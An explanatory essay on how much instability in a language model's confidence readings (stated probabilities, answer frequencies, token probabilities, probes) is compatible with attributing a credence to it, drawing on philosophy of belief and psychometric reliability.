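# How much confidence instability is compatible with attributing a credence to a language model

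## What a credence is and how confidence is read off a language model

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers developed the idea for people. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers report, for instance, that a model is 80% confident in an answer. But this number often changes when someone rephrases the question or simply repeats it.

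Take an invented case. Somebody puts one claim about Lake Baikal to a model in three wordings:

- "How likely is it, from 0 to 1, that Lake Baikal is more than 1,600 metres deep at its deepest point?" The model returns 0.90.
- "Give the probability that the greatest depth of Lake Baikal exceeds 1,600 metres." The model returns 0.75.
- "State, as a number between 0 and 1, your confidence that Lake Baikal has a maximum depth of over 1,600 metres." The model returns 0.60.

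None of the wordings gave the model any information about the lake. The model's credence in the claim might be 0.75, the average, with the wordings pushing the output up or down. It might instead have three credences, one for each wording, or none, in which case the numbers only look like degrees of belief. To choose between these possibilities, we need to know how much variation is compatible with having a credence, which depends on what a credence is and how the numbers are obtained.

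### Credence, outright belief and the next token

People mostly talk about belief as all or nothing. They believe a claim, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, points out that she believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but with a credence of about 0.9999 in the sum and about 0.9 in the weather. Belief with no degree attached is called outright belief, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to credence. On the threshold view, believing something is just having a credence in it above some threshold. Lotteries are a problem for any link this close. Someone who holds one ticket in a hundred should have a credence of 0.99 that it will lose, yet some philosophers deny that she should believe it will lose, because the same reasoning would lead her to believe that every ticket will lose, when one of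 them will win.

In the lake example, all three readings count as belief if the threshold is 0.5, but the last does not if the threshold is 0.7. A model could therefore answer "yes" every time without having a settled degree of confidence, so consistent answers are weak evidence of a stable credence.

A credence also differs from the probability of the next token, the word or word-fragment that a model adds at each step. After "The deepest lake in the world is", a model may divide its probability between "Lake", "Baikal" and "located". This split need not reflect anything like doubt about the lake, because writers finish such sentences in different ways. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that token probabilities attach to pieces of text rather than to propositions, as credences do. They also argue that researchers who credit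 models with confidence mostly mean it literally, as a claim about a mental state of the kind that helps to explain what people do. They regard it as plausible but unproven that models have such states. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, define a credence as a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. They use it as a standard for checking a model's outputs, without assuming that the model has a credence.

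### Four confidence readings

A confidence reading is any number that researchers take from a model as a measure of its confidence. Most readings fall into four kinds, and each kind is evidence about a credence only if a different assumption holds.

The most direct method is to ask the model for a probability, which it writes as text and a script extracts. Matta and colleagues first have the model answer a question, then ask it how probable it is that the answer is correct. Some researchers ask for words instead of numbers. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases with their ranges, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and the model returns only the phrase. Researchers choose how to convert the phrases into numbers, so two studies could record different confidence from identical output. "Unlikely" covers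 0.3 to 0.4 in that prompt, but Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) score it as 0.2 in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Using either numbers or words as a measure of confidence presupposes that the model has some access to its own state and reports it accurately.

An answer frequency can be measured without asking the model how confident it is. The researcher asks the model the same question many times in separate runs, groups the answers that mean the same, and calculates the share in one group. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, to use Keeling and Street's example, the frequency is 0.95. Matta and colleagues use 16 runs per question, few enough for chance to affect the result noticeably. If the model's long-run share is 0.75, the standard error of a 16-run frequency is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 0.11, compared with about 0.04 for 100 runs.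 Even with many runs, the definitions don't guarantee that the frequency equals the credence, because the randomness in repeated answers comes from the sampling procedure, while a credence expresses uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues call the premise that the two coincide "sampling faithfulness", and observe that researchers who study answer consistency usually rely on it without saying so.

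With a normalised token probability there is no need to sample the answer at all. The researcher shows the model a claim, asks "True or False?", and looks up the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token. The reading is

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

Suppose "True" gets probability 0.60, "False" gets 0.20, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The reading is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The division discards the probability on tokens like "triangle", which have no bearing on the claim. It also discards the probability on "probably" and "unsure", and Keeling and Street object that these do express an attitude to the claim. The same method works with "Yes" and "No", though the researcher must then decide whether to count "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" as "Yes".

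A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token, instead of the model's output. To build one, researchers run the model on statements or answers they know to be true or false, record the activations at a chosen token, and train the classifier to predict "true" or "false" from them. Given a new claim, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number's meaning depends on the chosen token. Of the two probes that Xia and colleagues test, SAPLMA uses the last token of the model's answer and P(IK) uses the last token of the question. P(IK) therefore gives the same value whatever answer follows, and is better understood as an estimate of whether the model knows the answer than as confidence in any particular claim. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations carry information about truth.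 Keeling and Street note that a state quite unlike belief, such as a desire that happened to correlate with the truth, could also carry that information.

These readings can disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 30 models and 10 tasks, and reports that stated confidence matches internal signals only weakly from item to item. This is a reason to take seriously Herrmann and Levinstein's argument, summarised in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), that attributing a belief to a model should depend on conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that a single verbal report is not enough.

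### What temperature does to the readings

Temperature is a setting, chosen by the user, that controls how random a model's sampling is. Before each token the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If x is a token's logit and T the temperature, the probability of token k is

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T).

A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it more evenly. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is inversely proportional to T. If a model gives "True" three times the probability of "False" at T = 1, the normalised reading is 0.75. At T = 0.5 the ratio becomes 9 to 1 and the reading 0.90. At T = 2 the ratio is about 1.7 to 1 and the reading 0.63. These three readings are close to those in the lake example, but here they all come from one wording and one unchanged model.

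Answer frequencies shift in the same way when the answer is a single token. As T approaches zero, the frequency of the most probable answer approaches 1, however narrow its lead. When the model states a probability, temperature affects how often it writes "0.75" or "0.9". At temperatures near zero, the stated number stops varying between runs, but this is due to the temperature setting and is not evidence of a firm credence. Temperature does not affect a probe's output when the text is fixed.

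Keeling and Street suggest that if any temperature is the right one, it is the one used in training, typically 1, with sampling from the whole distribution rather than only its most probable part. Researchers often use other settings. For example, Matta and colleagues sample at 0.5 and Xia and colleagues at 0.7, which makes frequencies more extreme than at 1. We therefore can't assume that a spread measured at one temperature will be the same at another.

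### When a change of wording is irrelevant

An irrelevant prompt change is one that gives no evidence about the proposition and does not change the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. Two wordings therefore concern the same proposition if no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. The three questions about the lake pass this test. Replacing "greatest depth" with "average depth" would change the proposition, and a well-informed model's confidence ought to fall because Baikal's average depth is less than half of 1,600 metres.

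Other changes keep the proposition the same but add evidence. "Lake Baikal is over 1,600 metres deep, isn't it?" suggests that the asker believes this, which is some evidence that it is true. "A hydrographic survey gives a depth of over 1,600 metres" is much stronger evidence. If the model's confidence rises after either, the increase may be too large, but it is not in itself a sign of instability.

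The most clearly irrelevant changes to a prompt are changes to its format or to a synonym in its instructions. Xia and colleagues hold the question fixed and alternate between phrases like "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". In a separate test they vary the request for confidence, asking for a number from 0 to 1, a percentage or a number from 0 to 10, and swapping "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty". Few people would say that asking for a percentage changes the question. Asking for "certainty" may change it, since zero certainty could mean being sure that the answer is wrong or having no idea, and having no idea is closer to a probability of 0.5 than to 0. The "certainty" prompt, as printed, also asks for a number up to 10, so it changes two things at once. Xia and colleagues concede that larger rewordings with exactly the same meaning are hard to construct.

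The test of sameness is open to dispute. It treats "1,600 metres" and "160,000 centimetres" as interchangeable, though converting one to the other takes some arithmetic. Worse, it counts "1 + 1 = 2" and the most obscure theorem as one proposition, because both hold in all possibilities, even though people can plainly be sure of one and doubt the other. Anyone who divides propositions more finely will accept fewer changes as irrelevant, and so will find less instability in the same data. Cues of tone are also hard to classify, because one that conveys somebody's opinion of the claim is slight evidence, while one that merely asks for a confident manner is not evidence at all. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports that attitude cues in the prompt inflate stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal signals.

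### Spread, and movement that is not spread

The spread of a model's readings for one proposition is their standard deviation. Readings of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 have a spread of 0.15, or 0.12 if one divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two. Resampling spread comes from repeating the same prompt, and rewording spread comes from changing the prompt in irrelevant ways. Keeling and Street treat differences between readings from equivalent prompts as a reason to doubt that token probabilities reveal credences at all, but one has to be sure that the wording caused the differences.

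A single sampled reading per wording mixes the spread from resampling with the spread from rewording. If the two are independent, their squares add, so a resampling spread of 0.10 and a rewording spread of 0.10 together give about 0.14. Much of the scatter in the lake readings might therefore come from random sampling. Xia and colleagues avoid the mixture with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so the remaining variation comes from the prompts. The other way is to average many samples for each wording, which also shows how large the resampling spread was.

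A credence is supposed to change when new evidence arrives. The standard Bayesian rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.75 that a lake is over 1,600 metres deep. It then receives a report that the lake is that deep, from a source with a 0.8 chance of reporting this if it is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. The odds go from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, so the credence should rise to 0.92. A model that still returned 0.75 after the report would be stable, but it would have failed to update on the evidence.

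### Why the scale matters

Odds also give a second way to measure a change in probability. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Equal changes in probability can correspond to very different changes in log-odds.

| Step | Change in probability | Odds before and after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 to 1, then 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |
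| 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.05 | 16 to 1, then 99 to 1 | 1.84 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.5 to 1, then 9 to 1 | 1.79 |

Going from 0.94 to 0.99 cuts the chance of being wrong from 6% to 1%. In log-odds, that change is slightly larger than the whole range of the lake readings.

Log-odds suit weighing evidence, because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount wherever the credence starts (the report about the lake adds ln 4, or 1.39). For betting, plain probability is the better scale. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simple rule for linking credences to bets, someone with a credence of 0.94 will pay up to $94 for a bet that returns $100, and someone with 0.99 will pay up to $99. The $5 difference is the same as between 0.50 and 0.55. One practical problem with log-odds is that they are infinite at 0 and 1, so a single reading of exactly 1.00 leaves the spread undefined unless the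 researcher trims it. Matta and colleagues find that stated probabilities and normalised token probabilities pile up near those extremes.

A tolerance, meaning the largest spread at which a rule still allows us to attribute a credence, must therefore be stated on a particular scale. A tolerance of 0.05 in probability allows readings of 0.50 and 0.55 and also readings of 0.94 and 0.99, but a tolerance of 0.5 in log-odds allows only the first pair.

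## Whether scattered readings can come from one credence

How far readings can vary and still come from one credence depends on what a credence is, as well as on the scale chosen. Philosophers have offered four main accounts. A credence might be an inner state that people report with error, a disposition to bet, the number that makes most sense of someone's behaviour, or something too basic to define. The lake readings of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 could come from a single credence on some of these accounts but not on others.

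### An inner state reported with error

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare judging a probability to surveying land. A surveyor's measured angles and distances usually conflict slightly with plane geometry, even though the land has a definite shape. They suppose that a person likewise has "true" probabilities, which obey the laws of probability but can't be observed, and that the numbers she states differ from these because she has trouble articulating them.

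In the simplest worked model, the stated log-odds follow a bell curve centered on the true log-odds. If the standard deviation is 0.5, someone whose true probability is 0.5 may report anything from 0.27 to 0.73.

The lake readings scatter more than this. Their log-odds are 2.20, 1.10 and 0.41, with a mean of 1.23 (a probability of 0.77) and a standard deviation of 0.90. If the errors are independent and centred on the true value, the mean of n readings has a standard error of 0.90/√n. A range of two standard errors either side of the mean puts the credence between 0.55 and 0.91 for three readings, and between 0.74 and 0.80 for a hundred readings with the same mean and spread. More readings can therefore make up for a large spread, and no spread is large enough to rule out a credence. Lindley and colleagues could not use this method with people, who remember their earlier answers and so cannot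 give independent repeats, but a model that starts each run with an empty conversation has no memory of its earlier answers.

A stable mean does not show that scattered readings come from one credence. Any list of numbers has a mean, and a random number generator that draws evenly between 0 and 1 has a very stable mean of 0.5 without having any beliefs. Lindley and colleagues assume that true probabilities exist "in some sense" rather than inferring this from the scatter. Phillips (1970), in *The ‘true probability’ problem*, had already argued for dropping the idea. He describes a probability judgement as a feeling of uncertainty that internal decision processes turn into a number. Many things can affect the feeling, the processes or both, so the answers need not reflect a fixed underlying number.

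The error account therefore needs evidence of a stable centre beyond the repeated answers, and the surveying method suggests comparing direct answers with values calculated from related ones. In one of Lindley and colleagues' examples, someone gives an energy crisis a probability of 0.7. She also gives it 0.5 if another event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, and she gives the other event 0.5. By the laws of probability, these last three answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 for the crisis, which is close to her direct answer. Combining the two estimates gives 0.67, with 2.7 times the precision of the direct answer alone. Randomly generated answers would agree this closely only by luck. If the averages of a model's direct and indirect answers, collected in separate runs, were similar across many claims, that would be better evidence of an underlying state than any number of repeats of one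 question.

### A disposition to bet

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the 1920s and 1930s, tied degrees of belief to action. The simplest version of their approach turns the earlier rule linking credences to bets into a definition, so that your credence is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which you are equally willing to buy or sell the bet. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, notes that it isn't clear whether they regarded credences as mere devices for explaining behaviour or as real mental states that we should describe in terms of behaviour.

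Either way, unsteady betting is no longer just measurement error. Suppose a model will buy a bet on the lake's depth at 0.90 under one wording and sell the same bet at 0.60 under another. Anyone who controls the wording can sell it the bet, buy it back and gain 0.30, whatever the depth is. Economists usually rely on a theorem by Leonard Savage, which Keeling and Street summarise. It derives a unique credence function from a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms. If a model's preference between two bets depends on the wording, it has no single set of preferences to which the theorem can apply, so this account, taken strictly, allows no such variation.

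If a credence is a disposition to bet at a stable rate, a model can have one without showing it in every reading. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it survives a fall. Philosophers say that the packing masks the fragility, because the glass would break if dropped without it. An awkward answer format could likewise mask a stable betting rate. To keep this from excusing any amount of scatter, researchers would have to say in advance what the mask is, remove it, and show that the readings converge. If the readings still ran from 0.60 to 0.90 after researchers had removed the odd formats, ambiguous words and sampling noise, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model has several narrower dispositions, each tied to a wording, rather than a single one.

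One kind of interference is harder to remove because the test itself produces it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that someone's degree of belief in a claim can differ from her degree of belief that it would be true if she bet on it. If an insomniac is offered a large bet that she will be asleep by midnight, the excitement may keep her awake, so she should bet at a lower rate than her credence before the offer. A bet can't change the depth of Lake Baikal, but mentioning money may still change how a model responds. A gap between a model's bets and its plain answers is therefore weaker evidence against its having a credence than a gap between two equivalent bets.

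### The number that best explains behaviour

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and David Lewis held, in different ways, that a being's beliefs and desires are the ones that make best sense of its whole pattern of behaviour, assuming it is at least roughly rational. Wilder applies this idea to language models in an essay on what he calls "LLM psychology". He describes a range from an agent whose response to one situation is no guide to its response to another, to an agent that always maximises expected utility by its own lights. We can't usefully describe the first agent as having beliefs. Wilder adds that being predictable is not enough, and that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs. An interpretation therefore needs some standard for what the agent ought to believe, given its information.

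How much scatter this allows depends on which choices we want to predict. Suppose the lake model buys a bet whenever the price is below its reading for the wording in use. A single credence of 0.75 predicts every choice correctly when the price is below 0.60 or above 0.90. Between those prices, it is wrong for some wordings. If prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the wordings are equally common, it mispredicts about 10% of choices, which is the average distance of the readings from 0.75. Someone who knew nothing about the model's view of the lake and used 0.5 would mispredict 25%. A credence of 0.75 is therefore worth attributing despite the spread of 0.15. But if every price lay between 0.60 and 0.90, it would mispredict about a third of choices.

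Attributing a credence in a claim to a model is not useful when the number we attribute predicts no better than one we could have chosen without asking the model about that claim. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask the equivalent question about beliefs and desires in general, which is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

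### A notion without a definition

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that all definitions of credence in terms of bets or preferences fail. One of their counterexamples is a Zen monk who has no preferences but can still, it seems, be more confident of some things than others. They concluded that "degree of belief" is a primitive notion, which we should accept because our best theory of rational belief and decision needs it.

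Primitivism helps the defender of scattered credences because it doesn't define credence in a way that requires steady bets. But it also sets no limit on how much the readings can scatter. This matters little for people, because we already have ordinary practices, as Lennertz observes, of ascribing degrees of confidence and predicting how people with them will act. Whether those practices work for language models is in dispute, so a primitivist who wants a limit for models has to take one from another account or from the theory of rational belief as a whole.

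### Keeling and Street's bridge principles

On any of these accounts, researchers need a way to infer a model's credence from its outputs. Keeling and Street consider rules, which they call bridge principles, for doing this from the probabilities of single tokens. Each begins with a prompt to affirm or deny a claim X.

Suppose that after such a prompt a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "Yes" and a combined 0.15 to other affirmative tokens, such as "sure" and "absolutely". It assigns 0.20 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably", and the remaining 0.08 to irrelevant tokens.

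- **The simple principle** equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.45. This is arbitrary, because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim just as much.
- **The additive principle** adds up all the affirmative tokens and gives 0.60. Now the probabilities of affirming and denying the claim sum to only 0.80, partly because tokens like "triangle" have a share.
- **The normalised principle** is the division described earlier, with the synonyms of "Yes" and "No" included: 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Its flaw, as before, is that it drops "probably" along with "triangle".

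A better principle would have to account for "probably" by combining the 0.12 chance that the model produces the word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the normalised principle. They define a model's credence in p by its answers to the question "Is it the case that p?", as the probability of assenting divided by the probability of assenting or dissenting. They deliberately exclude hedged answers, because a rational speaker's hedges should match her credence, and we couldn't check whether a model's do if they helped determine that credence. This is a good reason to exclude hedges, but doing so has an awkward consequence. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and "I'm not sure" 0.97 would have a credence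 of 0.67, based on answers it gives only 3% of the time.

Keeling and Street's last objection applies even if someone solves the problem of hedges. A model gives different output probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", but a credence belongs to the proposition, which is the same in both cases. If we read the credence off one prompt, our choice of prompt is arbitrary, and if we read one off each prompt, we attribute several credences in the same proposition to the model.

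The definition that Hofweber and colleagues propose doesn't avoid this, because it fixes a template for the question but not the sentence that expresses p. "Is it the case that Lake Baikal is more than 1,600 metres deep at its deepest point?" and "Is it the case that the greatest depth of Lake Baikal exceeds 1,600 metres?" both fit the template.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the difference. If two equivalent prompts gave 0.750 and 0.751, choosing one of them would be just as arbitrary as if they gave 0.60 and 0.90, though it would matter much less. The argument therefore can't establish how much variation to tolerate. It shows that a credence is not identical to the output probability after any one prompt, though that probability could still be a fair estimate of the credence. It doesn't show that models lack credences, and Keeling and Street don't claim that it does.

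### Averaging over wordings

An obvious reply is to average the readings over many wordings of the prompt. Keeling and Street accept in a footnote that this might deal with the differences between prompts, but they want an independent theoretical reason to expect the average to reveal the credence.

This is a fair demand, because an average depends on the choice of phrasings and scale. The three lake readings average 0.75. If someone adds seven more phrasings of the third question and each returns 0.60, the average falls to 0.645, although the model is the same and every reading is genuine. There is no standard set of phrasings to average over. Averaging the original three readings in log-odds instead of probabilities gives 0.77.

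The error account supplies one independent reason, which is that if each wording pushes the reading up or down at random, the pushes tend to cancel. They won't cancel if they share a direction, as they would if asking for a number always made a model sound more certain. Similarly, Lindley and colleagues say that combining estimates increases precision when each one contains valid information that the others lack, so seven near-copies of a question would add little.

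Interpretationism gives another reason to use the average, and researchers can test it. They could average a model's readings over ten wordings and see how well the result predicts the model's answers and choices under an eleventh. If the average predicted better than most of the individual readings across many claims, they would have grounds for using it without assuming a hidden true value. If readings from wordings similar to the eleventh always predicted better than the average, the average would summarize the prompts and tell us little about the model.

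### If models fail, do people?

People's probability judgements are also inconsistent. Lindley and colleagues report one author's estimates of how another would die: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for unnatural causes. The four should sum to 1 but come to 0.95. This is incoherence within one set of answers, not scatter between repeated answers. But people's answers also vary when they repeat a judgement, as later figures confirm.

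One argument relies on parity between models and people. If a certain amount of scatter rules out credences in a model, it should also rule them out in a person. But people have credences even though their judgements scatter, so that much scatter can't rule out credences in a model. Keeling and Street give some support for applying the same standard to both when they say that researchers credit models with the same kind of mental state that people have. They also suggest that a person's credence may dispose her to report numbers near it, even though no single report is reliable.

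We can hold models and people to the same standard and still treat the evidence differently. We have reasons besides the numbers people state to think they have degrees of confidence, such as how much they will pay for insurance or how long they will search for lost keys. We can therefore attribute scatter in their stated numbers to clumsy reporting. If a model's scattered numbers are the only evidence that it has a credence, we don't have that independent support. People's answers may also vary less than their confidence does, because someone who remembers saying "75%" last week may repeat it to be consistent.

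Holton (2014) takes a more radical view in *Intention as a Model for Belief*. He doubts that people have anything like credences as philosophers usually understand them, and argues that beliefs are stable, all-or-nothing states that let creatures with limited minds plan and coordinate. If he is right, parity still holds, but neither models nor people have credences.

Holton's scepticism is a minority view. *Games, Beliefs and Credences* replies that his attack on credence fails, although it reveals constraints on a theory of belief. *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) draws on cognitive psychology to argue that people have both all-or-nothing and graded beliefs, with neither kind more basic. In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers takes a position in between, arguing that beliefs containing analog representations of likelihood explain the data better than credences do. Analog representations stand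 for quantities roughly, as a sense of "about this many" does, and according to Carruthers almost every animal studied has them for likelihood. On such a view, we should expect some scatter whenever people turn a rough magnitude into an exact percentage.

If people have credences, parity therefore requires the tolerance for models to be at least as large as the scatter in people's judgements, after allowing for memory. Staying within that limit doesn't show that a model has a credence, because a random process with a narrow range would also stay within it.

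### Fragments and personas

Scattered readings might also come from several real credences instead of one. Some philosophers think that people hold beliefs in separate fragments and use only some of them in any given situation. David Lewis gave the example that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the conflict because he used different parts of what he believed on different occasions. Lennertz explores the related idea that credences may be a kind of acceptance, an attitude that guides a person's actions in one context without committing them to the truth of what they accept.

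Fragmentation would treat a model's readings of 0.90 and 0.60 as two credences that different contexts activate. This explains nothing if each wording gets its own fragment. To be informative, fragmentation requires that we can identify the contexts without looking at the readings, and that readings within each context agree closely. If twenty prompts about engineering all gave about 0.90 and twenty about tourism all gave about 0.60, fragmentation would be a serious hypothesis. It is much less plausible when the wording changes from "How likely is it" to "Give the probability".

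Research on the characters that models adopt suggests a mechanism for this idea. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use "persona" to mean a stable, recognisable profile of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activations that correspond to personality traits, and moving the activations along them changes behaviour across many topics. Beckmann and Butlin infer that a trained model contains many paths of inference, some of which may contradict each other, and that the persona determines which are active.

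In 2026, Lampinen and colleagues studied the direction that encodes whether a model represents a claim as true, and found that what it encodes depends on the persona. A probe that follows this direction may therefore read the current character's view, and the model may not have a neutral opinion underneath.

This raises the question of who or what would hold the credence. Beckmann and Butlin review several candidates, including the model itself (its architecture and weights) and the virtual instance (the model as it runs in a single conversation). They consider the virtual instance a strong candidate, along with a persona within a single conversation and a persona that the model takes up across many.

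The choice of holder affects what a spread measures. When researchers put each wording to a model in a fresh conversation, the three lake readings come from three virtual instances. If these instances are the holders, each has given only one answer, and the spread is disagreement between near-identical subjects. It still shows how small a difference is enough to change the answer. Asking one instance repeatedly wouldn't settle the matter, because its earlier answers remain in the conversation, which raises the same memory problem that Lindley and colleagues found in people.

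If the holder of the credence is the model, or a persona that recurs across conversations, the three readings belong to one subject. On the persona view, researchers should discard any reading where the prompt changed the persona. They might check for this using work by Lu and colleagues, which Beckmann and Butlin describe. Lu's team had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. A researcher could measure whether rewording a prompt moves a model along this axis. Rewording a question about a lake probably wouldn't, in which case a change of persona could not explain the spread in the readings.

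Dividing up holders has a drawback, just as dividing up fragments does. On the interpretationist view that Beckmann and Butlin attribute to Goldstein and Lederman, we should look for entities whose behaviour a simple, coherent set of beliefs can predict, without dividing the system too finely. If each wording had its own holder, every reading would be perfectly stable, but there would be nothing left for the holder's beliefs to predict.

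### Weaker attributions

Even if a model's confidence readings vary too much to justify attributing a single numerical credence to it, the model may still have something like a degree of belief. We can make an attribution that demands less than a precise number.

| Attribution | What the readings must show |
|---|---|
| Point: a credence of about 0.77 | Scatter around a centre for which there is independent evidence |
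| Band: a credence between 0.60 and 0.90 | Steady limits under new wordings, with nothing to favour one value between them |
| Ordering: more confident of this claim than of that one | The same ranking under every wording, even if the numbers move |
| Nothing | No more similarity between readings for one claim than between readings for different claims |

A band describes a state that is itself inexact, so further readings would locate its edges more precisely without bringing them together. The range from 0.55 to 0.91 calculated earlier was instead a margin of error around a single value, and it would shrink as readings accumulated. *The Measurement of Belief* develops this kind of inexact measurement, with an upper and a lower probability in place of one number. The model would reliably buy bets priced below 0.60 and sell bets priced above 0.90, but it would follow no fixed rule in between.

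The order in which a model ranks claims by confidence can stay the same even when the ranges of its readings overlap. Suppose the three wordings give 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 for the claim about Lake Baikal, and 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 for a claim about another lake. The ranges overlap between 0.60 and 0.70, but the Baikal claim gets the higher number under every wording, because the wordings move both numbers in the same direction. Researchers can also establish an ordering directly by asking which of two events is more probable, as Lindley and colleagues note. If changing the wording reversed the order of some pairs but not others, the model would have a partial ordering, which might still separate claims it treats as near-certain from claims it treats as very unlikely.

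A model in the bottom row could still have outright beliefs, since it could answer "yes" consistently even if its confidence numbers varied. It would then be much like people as Holton sees them, with stable beliefs but no underlying credences.

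## What test-retest reliability requires

Even the weakest attribution of confidence to a model requires that its readings for one claim resemble each other more than they resemble its readings for other claims. In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits with tests and questionnaires, researchers express this comparison as a reliability coefficient and have conventions for how high it should be. These conventions are fairly arbitrary, and the coefficient depends partly on which claims the researcher asks about, so they can't simply be adopted as a tolerance for language models.

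### How much of the variation is error

Classical test theory, the simplest theory of measurement in psychology, splits every reading into two parts:

reading = true score + error.

The true score is the average reading over infinitely many independent repetitions, and the error in a particular reading is its difference from that average. For a language model, the repetitions might be runs of one prompt or different wordings of one question. Every claim has a true score by definition, even if a random number generator produces the readings, so the existence of a true score is not evidence that the model has a credence.

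Suppose a researcher takes readings for many claims, and the errors are unrelated to the true scores. The variance of the readings (the square of their standard deviation) is then the variance of the true scores, σ_T², plus the variance of the errors, σ_E². Reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

R = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²).

Koo and Li (2016) illustrate this in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* with invented measurements of how far six patients can bend a joint in the lower spine. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors have a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43.

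Researchers can't observe the true scores, but they can estimate R from repeated readings. Two readings for the same claim share a true score and have independent errors, so the covariance between first and second readings across claims is σ_T². Dividing this by the variance of the readings gives the reliability R, which is therefore the expected correlation between one round of readings and the next.

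With more than two rounds, the usual estimate is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive its simplest form, the one-way ICC, from the same equation. If there are k readings for each claim, the researcher calculates two quantities:

- MSW, the mean square within claims, is the variance of the readings around their own claim's mean, averaged over the claims. It estimates σ_E².
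- MSB, the mean square between claims, is k times the variance of the claims' means. It estimates kσ_T² + σ_E², because some error remains in each mean.

Solving for the two variances and putting them into the formula for R gives

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW).

The result is 1 when the readings for each claim agree perfectly and the claims differ from one another. It is close to 0 when the claims' means differ no more than they would from error alone, and it can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

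The square root of MSW is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one reading. It is in effect the model's spread pooled over all the claims. Unlike the ICC, it is in the same units as the readings.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

What counts as error depends on what the researcher varies. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) defines test-retest reliability as the stability of scores when a researcher gives the same instrument to the same entity again, and parallel-forms reliability as the consistency of scores across prompts with equivalent meanings. Variation in a model's confidence across repeated samples of the same prompt lowers test-retest reliability, while variation across rewordings lowers parallel-forms reliability. In a companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), Lin requires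 evidence of both kinds of reliability before researchers make claims about a model's own psychological properties.

At a temperature of zero, a model's test-retest reliability will be close to 1 for any set of claims that get different confidence numbers, but rewording the prompt could still change every number.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, varied both the temperature and the prompt. Two OpenAI models repeatedly judged which of two answers to a question was better. At the default temperature of 1, about 14% of each model's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on that question. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 3% for GPT-4o-mini and 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation is probably because the provider's computing setup isn't perfectly repeatable. Yagubyan tried a second prompt at the default temperature, with 20 runs per question, and the majority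 verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because the second prompt added step-by-step instructions, and a question on which the model was nearly evenly split could change sides by chance even over 20 runs.

Parallel-forms reliability matters more for credences, because a credence belongs to a proposition and not to a sentence.

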